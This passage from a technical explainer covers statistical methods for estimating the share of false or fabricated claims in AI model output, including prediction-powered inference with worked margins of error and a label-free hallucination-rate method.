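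estimate = average score of the unchecked claims − average of (score − label) among the checked claims

The label is 1 for a false claim and 0 for a true one. Suppose a detector gives 10,000 unchecked claims an average score of 0.27. People check 200 others, drawn at random from the same texts. These also average 0.27, but only 22% are false. The scores are therefore 0.05 too high on average, so the estimated share of false claims among the 10,000 is 22%.

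So far the scores have added nothing, because the checks alone also give 22%. The scores help when the sample is unrepresentative by chance. If the 200 claims had happened to score higher than usual, averaging 0.30, and 25% of them were false, the checks alone would have given 25%. The scores would still be 0.05 too high on average, so the corrected estimate would remain 22%.

The 95% margin for the checks alone is 1.96 times the standard deviation of the labels divided by the square root of their number. With 200 checks and 22% of the claims false, the standard deviation is 0.41, and the margin is 1.96 × 0.41 / √200 = 5.7 points. Prediction-powered inference replaces 0.41 with the standard deviation of the score minus the label. If this is 0.33, the margin falls to 4.6 points. Reaching that margin without the scores would take about 310 checks. With 10,000 unchecked claims, the uncertainty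 they add is negligible.

Angelopoulos and colleagues needed fewer labels on real data, though the size of the reduction varied. They needed 189 labelled images instead of 449 to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, and 764 labels instead of 900 for a question about gene activity. The uncorrected predictions gave narrow intervals that missed the true value in every application.

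The method doesn't require calibrated scores or assume anything about how the detector works, but the checked claims must be a random sample of the claims being measured. In Lee and colleagues' simulation, the estimate became biased when the labels came from data with a different share of correct answers. Checking only the claims that look suspicious, without adjusting for that choice, would also bias the estimate.

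The detector must also not have been trained on the checked claims, or its scores on them will look too accurate. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic, 2023) offers a method for when the same few labels have to be used both to train the detector and to correct it. This method gives more precise results than setting some of the labels aside for training.

Poor scores can make the interval wider than it would be with the checks alone. *PPI++* (2023) prevents this by giving the scores a weight, chosen from the data, that shrinks when they are uninformative. The linear probe is too inaccurate for the Rogan-Gladen correction to be worthwhile, but with the best weight, even its simple yes-or-no flags would reduce the standard deviation from 0.41 to about 0.35. If an AI labeller checks the 200 claims instead of people, its errors will carry over into the estimate.

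*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also combines a few human labels with many automatic ones. It uses constrained maximum likelihood, which finds the failure rate that best fits all the labels while keeping the unknown quantities within set limits.

### Estimating a rate without labels

In *Estimating the Hallucination Rate of Generative AI*, Jesson, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate the rate without human checks. They studied prompts that contain several solved examples of a task, such as news items with their categories, followed by an unsolved one. The model first extends the list of solved examples with ones it invents. The method then samples answers to the original question and tests how probable each would be if the invented examples were also in the prompt. An answer counts as a hallucination if it is among the least probable. Repeating this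 with many invented lists gives an estimated rate.

With Llama-2-7B, the estimate followed the error rate closely on three tasks, including sorting news and judging whether film reviews were positive. It was much less accurate on three harder tasks, where the model did little better than guessing. On artificial problems with a known hallucination rate, the estimate tended to be too low. The estimate also depends on how improbable an answer must be to count as a hallucination, and it matched the error rate only when all but very probable answers counted.

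Each task comes with its own examples, so the method measures uncertainty about the task rather than recall of facts. Like semantic entropy, it will probably miss false claims the model makes consistently, because the invented examples will tend to agree with them.

### No answer key for recall

All these corrections estimate the share of claims that have whatever property the labels mark. If the labels come from fact-checking, the result is the share of false claims. Suppose 22% of a model's claims are false, including 8% of all its claims that come from strong associations with the subject, and another 5% are true by lucky guesses. The fabricated share is then 22 − 8 + 5 = 19%. Checking more facts would narrow the margin of error around 22% but would not measure the 8% or the 5%. In Cheang and colleagues' data, changing only how such associations were counted moved the recalled share between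 28.5% and 40%.

To correct a fabrication detector's scores, researchers would need its error rates on claims that a model certainly made up and on claims it certainly recalled. Specific claims about invented people are almost certainly made up, and exact birth dates that a model gets right are almost certainly recalled. But those dates mostly belong to well-known people, so fame could again explain the detector's success. The error rates also might not hold for obscure real people, about whom a model may have stored only some facts.

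When reliable error rates are missing, Edwards and colleagues suggest trying a range of plausible ones. For example, a detector that flags 30% of a model's claims as fabricated might catch 60% to 90% of the fabricated claims and wrongly flag 5% to 20% of the others. The fabricated share could then be anywhere from 14% to 45%, even if the detector had scored so many claims that sampling error was negligible.
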